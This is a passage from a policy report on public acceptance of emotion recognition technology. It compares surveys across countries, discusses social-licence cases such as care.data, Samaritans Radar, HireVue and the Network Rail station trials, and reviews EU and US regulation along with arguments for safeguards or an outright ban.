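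In the study by Yi and colleagues, a third of the sample (167 people) answered as family caregivers, and the rest imagined using the emotion-recognising device themselves. Caregivers were slightly keener on the device and slightly less worried about the data. The researchers didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, but their direction is plausible, because the device would reassure caregivers while monitoring someone else's feelings. Among caregivers, 66.5% thought the user should make the final decision after the device recognised an emotion, and 21.0% would let the device act by itself.

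### Whether national differences survive

Set side by side, the figures suggest enormous differences between countries.

| Who answered | What they judged | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 506 Chinese adults, 2026 | Trying a home-care device that recognises emotions | 86.6% |
| 283 Japanese students in Japan, 2020 | Managers using AI | 64% |
| 79 Chinese students in Japan, 2020 | Managers using AI | 42% |
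| 32 European and North American students in Japan, 2020 | Managers using AI | 25% |
| 1,504 Australian adults, 2026 | Biometric analysis of a person's emotional state | 18% |
| 11,004 American adults, 2022 | Employers using face recognition to analyse expressions | 9% |

Measured acceptance was nearly five times as high among the Chinese adults as among the Australian adults, but the two groups answered different questions. The Chinese respondents said whether they would try something meant to help them recover, whereas the Australians rated their comfort with an analysis that had no stated purpose. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that views of AI vary by both place and area of application, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to either one.

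Acceptance could depend heavily on a system's purpose, even among people of the same nationality. Only 42% of the Chinese students accepted AI managers, 45 points below the share of Chinese adults who would try a home-care device. That gap is wider than the one between Japanese and Western students, and nationality can't explain it because both samples were Chinese. Other differences between the samples may contribute, including the more than five years between the surveys.

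Americans are also more favourable when the question resembles the Chinese one. Although they report low comfort with emotion AI in general, they rated every helpful chatbot and robot above the midpoint in the 2026 survey by Mathur and her colleagues. They were less keen to use these services themselves. Concerns also look similar across countries. In China, 57.9% of respondents worried about leaks or misuse, while 68% of Britons worried about where the data from an emotion-sensing toy would go.

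Only the student survey used the same questions for people from many countries, so purpose and wording can't explain its differences. Japanese students were 39 points more accepting than Western (European and North American) students. The margin of error is about 16 points either way because the survey included only 32 Western students, but the gap is still substantial. The 17-point gap between Chinese and Western students could be due to chance.

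Mantello and colleagues attribute East Asian acceptance to Confucian ethics, which emphasise duty and harmony over individual rights, but their own figures fit this explanation poorly. The Chinese students were 22 points less accepting than the Japanese, and most of them were worried or neutral. In the regional model, East Asia scored 1.78 and Europe 1.36, but South-East Asia (1.58) and South Asia (1.51) were close to North America (1.53), so the scores don't show a general divide between Asia and the West. Mantello and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of nearly 500 people in which Americans were the most positive about robots and the Japanese were more negative.

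The student groups also differed in more than nationality. The Japanese were studying in their own country, whereas the Europeans and Americans had moved to a small Japanese city for university, and people who make that choice may differ from their compatriots in how they feel about authority or technology. The Japanese students may well have been more relaxed about AI managers than their Western classmates, but 32 people on one campus can't show how Europeans and North Americans in general compare with the Japanese.

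## How such systems gain, keep or lose social licence

Surveys in Britain, Australia, Japan and elsewhere record what people say they would tolerate. An organisation that wants to run an emotion recognition system for years needs lasting permission from the people it affects, and survey percentages don't show how to get that permission or what would end it. Mining companies faced this problem well before technology companies did.

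### From mines to medical records

In 1997 Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, told World Bank staff that mining companies needed a "social licence" to operate. A year earlier, waste from a Philippine mine that Placer Dome partly owned had poured into a river. Local people in several countries were also obstructing mines that had all the required government permits.

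In 2011, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier set out a model of social licence. They treated it as a community's view of whether a company and its local operations are acceptable, and divided it into levels, each of which a company reaches by passing a test.

| Level | What the community does | Test for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | Blocks the project or threatens to, through protests, boycotts or lawsuits | – |
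| Acceptance | Tolerates the project and keeps an eye on it | Legitimacy: people think the company respects their norms and treats them fairly |
| Approval | Supports the project and wants it to continue | Credibility: the company gives honest information and keeps its promises |
| Identification | Sees the company's interests as its own and defends it | Trust: people are willing to depend on the company's goodwill |

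Most emotion recognition systems could gain only acceptance, since few people would campaign to keep them. Boutilier and Thomson soon divided the legitimacy test into economic and socio-political legitimacy. The first depends on whether people expect to gain from the project, and the second on whether it respects their way of life. A music app that analyses voices could have economic legitimacy because listeners like its playlists, but still lack socio-political legitimacy.

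Unlike a legal licence, a social licence has no issuer, written conditions or expiry date. Nobody can say exactly who belongs to the community, or how many of its members must object before the licence is lost, so a company can simply announce that it has one. Owen and Kemp argued in 2013 that the mining industry used the idea of social licence mainly to reduce the risk of opposition. Under that approach, a quiet community counts as contented even if its people are only resigned. Dwight Newman, a Canadian law professor, warned in 2014 that an unelected group could use a "social licence" to veto a project that an elected government had approved.

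Social licence is harder to give or withdraw for emotion-recognition software than for a mine. People who live near a mine can see it and block the road. Passengers whose faces a camera scores for emotion don't know one another and often don't know about the camera, so they can neither give permission nor withdraw it.

England's care.data programme is a well-known example of a data project that had legal authority but no social licence. The National Health Service (NHS) planned to copy records from every general practice into a central database each month, for planning, research and other purposes, unless patients opted out. The NHS suspended the programme in February 2014 because of the outcry, within weeks of starting its information campaign, and closed it in 2016.

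Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, explain why care.data collapsed although it was lawful. They draw on the idea of social licence from mining and on the sociologist Everett Hughes's older idea that society licenses certain occupations to do what others may not. Patients tell a general practitioner (GP) about their depression on that basis. Care.data sent this information out of the surgery, which broke with what patients expected of a GP. Vezyridis and Timmons, in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, analyse the programme with the theory of contextual integrity, which suits cases where information leaves the setting in which people confided it.

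The other two reasons that Carter and colleagues give concern honesty and purpose. The NHS sent its leaflet to households rather than named patients, so people could mistake it for junk mail. The leaflet explained the benefits but not the risks, and it contained no opt-out form. The programme had six aims, including economic growth, and people were unsure whether insurers might get the data. Patients who would gladly have helped researchers couldn't tell whether their data would be used for research or for profit.

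Planners had reason to expect more support, because in 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had reported strong public support for research with medical records and urged boldness. But Carter and colleagues point out that most evidence of patients' support comes from people who agreed to a particular study, often of an illness they had themselves. Support for the idea of research with medical records did not carry over to a programme that enrolled everyone. The same caution applies to the middling ratings Americans gave emotion recognition in health care, because they were not agreeing to any actual hospital's system.

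Carter and colleagues say a social licence depends on non-exploitation, service of the public good, and reciprocity, which starts with two-way communication. In their view, not everyone has to agree, but reasonable citizens should be able to recognise both the decision and how the organisation reached it as defensible. They cite a Scottish programme for linking health data that based its rules on public engagement. Guidance from the University of Edinburgh (2021) adds that an organisation must keep earning its licence for as long as its project lasts.

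### A charity's app for spotting distress

Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up. The app scanned the tweets of everyone the subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself", and emailed the subscriber an alert with advice on offering help. It did not notify the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent.

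Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter to talk to one another. They pointed out that a stalker or an abusive former partner could subscribe too, and would learn when their target was at their lowest. Samaritans first replied that the tweets were public. It then let people opt out, but only if they had heard of the app and asked. It suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, thought the app had probably not complied with the law.

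The Samaritans app doesn't fit well with the explanation that people accept an inference when a trusted organisation uses it to help them. Samaritans was widely trusted, the app was meant to prevent suicide, and the people who got the alerts could already read the tweets. But the app turned a remark among friends into a warning that its author might be suicidal, and it changed the terms on which that information was shared. It failed the legitimacy test because nobody had asked the people it monitored. Better software would not have solved the problem, since a more accurate app would also have been more useful to stalkers.

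### An interview company that stopped analysing faces

The American company HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews for employers. Applicants answer set questions alone in front of a webcam. In October 2019 *The Washington Post* reported that more than 100 employers had used the system on over a million applicants, and that facial movements could make up 29% of a score. The software was meant to predict job performance, not identify emotions, but it used the same facial movements as emotion recognition systems.

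Applicants knew they were on camera but didn't know which movements raised or lowered their score, and those the software marked down had no practical way to find out why. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for unfair and deceptive practices. From January 2020 an Illinois law required employers to explain the use of AI in video interviews and get applicants' consent first.

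HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. Its chief executive told *WIRED* that the analysis had not been worth the concern it caused. The company also said that its language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis added little to its predictions. Because HireVue gave up something it hardly needed, its decision is weak evidence that public pressure can make a company abandon a valuable system.

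HireVue went on scoring what applicants said after it stopped analysing their faces. That change would not have made applicants much more comfortable, since Roemmich and Andalibi's respondents only slightly preferred the analysis of speech and text. HireVue also publicised an outside audit as evidence of fairness, although the auditors had examined only one kind of assessment. An audit that covers less than a company suggests can damage the company's credibility when people already doubt it.

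HireVue's customers are employers, who could take their business elsewhere when the publicity turned bad, while applicants could only decline the interview and give up their chance at the job. Effective pressure on the company probably came through employers' concern for their own reputation, so it could keep its market without permission from the people it scored.

### Cameras that passengers did not know about

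In June 2024 *WIRED* reported on trials in which Network Rail used Amazon software at British stations. Documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained through freedom of information requests described trials at eight stations over about two years, mostly for purposes such as spotting trespassers, overcrowding and slippery floors. They also described using the software to analyse passengers' age, gender and emotions from images that a camera would capture when they crossed a virtual line near the ticket barriers. The documents mentioned measuring passenger satisfaction and increasing revenue from advertising and shops.

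Passengers found out from the press. In one of the documents, a member of staff had answered a question about whether anyone might object or find the system intrusive by saying that typically people would not, but that there was "no accounting for some people". Nine years earlier, half of the Britons in McStay's first survey had objected to advertising screens that read faces, so there was already evidence that many people might object. In October 2022 the ICO had also warned organisations against emotion analysis because it doubted that the technology worked.

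A company that worked on the trials told *WIRED* that the emotion and demographic analysis had stopped before the trials ended, and that nobody had stored the images. If so, public reaction can't have stopped the analysis, because the public didn't yet know about it. Network Rail replied that it follows the law on surveillance. ViaQuatro defended its screens in São Paulo in much the same way, and neither reply addresses the question of permission.

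The purposes of Network Rail's trials may have done as much damage as the secrecy. Many passengers would probably tolerate a camera that detects a person on the tracks. But Network Rail gave them a reason to wonder what the safety cameras were for when it added mood detection and advertising to the same trials. Care.data had the same weakness because it listed economic growth alongside better treatment as an aim.

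### A warning system that every new car must have

Drowsiness monitoring has met far less resistance. A 2019 EU regulation made drowsiness and attention warnings compulsory in new car models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. A separate system that warns distracted drivers followed, for new models from July 2024 and for all new cars from July 2026. Some carmakers infer drowsiness from steering and others film the driver's eyes. The carmaker supplies the system, which runs in the car and warns the driver.

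The regulation also bars the systems from continuously recording or keeping any data beyond what they need to work, requires them to delete data immediately after processing, and prohibits anyone from passing it to third parties. These limits address the fear of function creep, for example that insurers could buy records of drivers' tiredness. That fear probably lowered acceptance of emotion recognition in cars.

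EU law also classes fatigue, like pain, as a physical state rather than an emotion, so systems may detect drowsiness more freely. This distinction is reasonable and convenient for carmakers, but a camera that detects drooping eyelids could also be used to detect anger. The data limits apply to the warning systems, and a carmaker that inferred the driver's mood would have to meet other rules.

The lack of protest does not show that drivers have given their permission, as it might reflect resignation or ignorance. Anyone who buys a new car in the EU gets the system, many may not know how it works, and most Britons in McStay's 2020 survey rejected emotion recognition in cars. The case for acceptance is still better here than for the station cameras, because the software protects the person it monitors and gives the result only to them. At worst, its mistakes annoy the driver or, more seriously,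 leave them without a warning when they are falling asleep. A missed warning leaves them no worse off than in an older car, unless they had come to rely on the system.

### The safeguards people ask for

In its 2026 survey, the OAIC also asked Australians what conditions were essential before an organisation used AI to make a decision that might affect them. Some 96% wanted at least one, the same share as in 2023. The table compares some of these conditions, each with the closest EU rule for permitted uses of emotion recognition. A dash means the published results give no 2023 figure.

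| Condition | Essential, 2023 | Essential, 2026 | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to have a person review the decision | 73% | 81% | Human oversight of the system, from December 2027 |
| Being told that AI is in use | 71% | 79% | Notice to the people exposed, since August 2026 |
| No use of personal information to train outside AI systems without consent | – | 76% | Data protection law, which doesn't always require consent |
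| Being able to challenge the decision | 64% | 72% | A right to an explanation of some decisions |
| Proof that the AI is accurate | 56% | 70% | Accuracy requirements, from December 2027 |
| Tests for bias and discrimination | 57% | 68% | Checks of the training data for bias, from December 2027 |

Demand for proof of accuracy rose most, by 14 points. Part of the increase may come from the OAIC's change of panel, and the question covered all kinds of AI decisions. Respondents can also easily tick a long list of protections because they give nothing up by doing so. But the two demands that rose most, for proof of accuracy and tests for bias, concern weaknesses that researchers have repeatedly found in emotion recognition.

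Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports similar demands in the United States. About three quarters of respondents said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, and as many said schools should disclose when they use it to evaluate students. Fewer than 6% disagreed. About 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, while 25% preferred little regulation.

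Human review would protect people less from emotion recognition than from most other AI. If software wrongly refuses a loan because it misread an income, a reviewer can check the payslip, but if it labels a worker resentful, the reviewer has only the worker's denial. To be useful, a right of review would need a rule that the person's own account prevails.

People also want to be asked for their consent, as Australians did in a 2024 survey about facial recognition. Explaining a system to people without asking for their consent gives them no choice about its use.

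### What the law provides

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a law about emotion recognition. It bans the practice in workplaces and educational institutions, one of nine prohibitions listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Marassi (2025) notes in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that the guidelines the Commission approved two days later are not binding. The guidelines interpret the ban's medical and safety exceptions narrowly, so employers can't use those exceptions to justify monitoring staff for burnout or general stress.

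In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act's ban as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the article containing the ban doesn't repeat the word "biometric". CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists systems that infer emotions from written text among those the ban doesn't cover. Only courts can settle what the article means, and they could read it more broadly.

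HRD, a magazine for human resources staff, reports in *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* that the guidelines cover inferences from keystrokes. An employer in the EU may therefore not use the rhythm of an employee's typing to infer that they are angry, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from using software to look for anger in the words of the finished email. Clicks and listening history also fall outside the definition. The law thus distinguishes sharply between facial expressions and digital communications, which Americans rated as almost equally sensitive.

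Data protection law applies to messages and browsing records, and the AI Act separately bans harmful manipulation, whatever data a system uses. A social network that inferred low mood from posts and exploited it could break that ban, but only if it caused harm or was likely to. An employer breaks the ban on emotion recognition at work just by using the system.

The setting matters as much as the data. Under the EU AI Act, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions from their voices, but according to CMS it may track its customers' emotions on the same call. Job interviews count as part of the workplace, so an employer may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act does not ban emotion recognition in general.

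The Act differs most from what some lawmakers wanted on police use. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes a paper in which the legal scholar Bouchagiar argues that the Act falls short of the European Parliament's plans. Parliament had proposed an unconditional ban on inferring emotions for law enforcement, because of doubts about the science and the risk of bias. The final Act permits it as a high-risk use. This fits badly with opinion in Britain, where only a minority were comfortable with using biometric data to test truthfulness, although Britain is no longer in the EU.

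High-risk systems will have to meet standards of accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a package of amendments postponed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of them would have begun. For systems such as emotion recognition, they now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

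The Act's transparency rules came into force on time in August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). They require organisations that use emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them, except in some police work. A metro operator in the EU that installed screens like São Paulo's today would have to inform passengers, but the Act would not require it to get their agreement or, until December 2027, to meet the Act's accuracy standards. It would meet the Australians' demand to be told, but not most of their other conditions.

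American law is patchier. Andalibi wrote in *Emotion AI Will Not Fix the Workplace* (March 2025) that emotion AI was spreading in American workplaces without targeted regulation. A California bill, AB 1221, would have barred employers from using emotion recognition to monitor workers, but it did not pass in the 2025 session. Since January 2026, California's privacy rules have required businesses to assess the risks before using personal information to train emotion recognition. Since the same month, Illinois has required employers to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing.

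In August 2025 Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. This is the clearest American restriction on emotion recognition, and it applies to the setting where Americans are most comfortable with the technology. Lawmakers were responding to chatbots that offer therapy, but the law also rules out the emotion detection that some patients had hoped would make providers take them seriously.

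Two other states now require software to look for distress. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions (chatbots that simulate a relationship) to have a procedure for detecting signs that a user is thinking of suicide and referring them to crisis services. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. These systems analyse text, as Samaritans Radar did, but the user is writing to the software, and the response goes to them instead of to someone who follows them.

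### Safeguards or refusal

Some researchers and campaigners think no safeguard can earn social licence for certain uses, or for any use. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority in December 2024, EPIC, the campaign group that had complained about HireVue, argued for a ban on emotion recognition in every setting. One reason is that the software may not be able to do what its makers claim. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) uses the term "impossible AI" for systems that can never perform their task and argues that they need separate regulation. On this view, testing such a system for bias and putting a person in charge would make it look respectable without making it work.

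The argument that emotion recognition is inaccurate is strong against a camera that claims to detect anger from one frame, but weaker against the technology as a whole. Software does recover some information about how people feel, and a system that is sometimes wrong can still be useful to someone who can correct it. Anyone who objected only on grounds of inaccuracy would also have to drop their objection if accuracy improved enough.

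A better argument for refusal is that some harms occur even when the systems are accurate. Emine Akar's *When machines misread our feelings* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2025) proposes a right to emotional privacy, which includes the right to stay "emotionally opaque" and to express a feeling without anyone recording or classifying it. Akar expects people under observation to start performing, as some of the American workers said they would. A student who hides confusion from a camera also hides it from the teacher, which defeats the camera's purpose.

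Researchers working on technical safeguards have so far paid little attention to such harms. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that tried to protect privacy in emotion AI with methods such as encryption, or training a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Only four described the concerns of the people affected in any depth. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes refuse to design the technology at all. Their review doesn't show that legal safeguards also fail, because a law can forbid a use of the data, while encryption only protects the data on its way to that use.

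A ban in every setting would also stop people from using these systems by choice. A driver may want a system's warnings, and someone alone with a chatbot at night may be glad that it detects signs of despair. Most Australians are uncomfortable with the analysis of emotions, which is a good reason not to impose it on them but a poor reason to forbid it to the minority who are comfortable with it. Likewise, if most people came to like emotion recognition in job interviews, an employer still would not have permission to use it on the trans applicants who expect it to produce unfair results for them.

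*A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025) proposes a safeguard stricter than consent but short of a ban: a legal duty of loyalty on those who process emotion data. Such a duty generally obliges an organisation not to use what it learns about people against their interests, whatever they have agreed to. This fits the surveys, in which people were most comfortable when the organisation and the data subject wanted the same thing. It would also cover cases that consent handles badly, such as when a lonely user clicks "agree" and the app then sells them companionship.

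The duty also helps identify which uses to refuse. A car that warns its driver can serve that driver's interests, but an employer choosing between applicants can't be loyal to all of them. Applicants who refuse the analysis lose the job, so their consent has little value, and notice, audits and human review don't remove the basic conflict. These grounds justify the EU's workplace ban even if the software becomes accurate, and they support extending it to employees' written messages.

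Permission is harder to obtain in public places, because a passenger who reads a sign about the cameras still has to catch the train. A transport authority that wanted to find people in distress could ask passengers beforehand, publish its error rates, keep advertisers out and stop if the system did not help. People might then accept the cameras, as they seem to accept the warnings in cars. Carter and colleagues distinguish this kind of engagement from public relations exercises that try to win people over to a decision experts have already taken. The passengers' answer would count as permission only if the authority was prepared to accept a refusal and not install the cameras.
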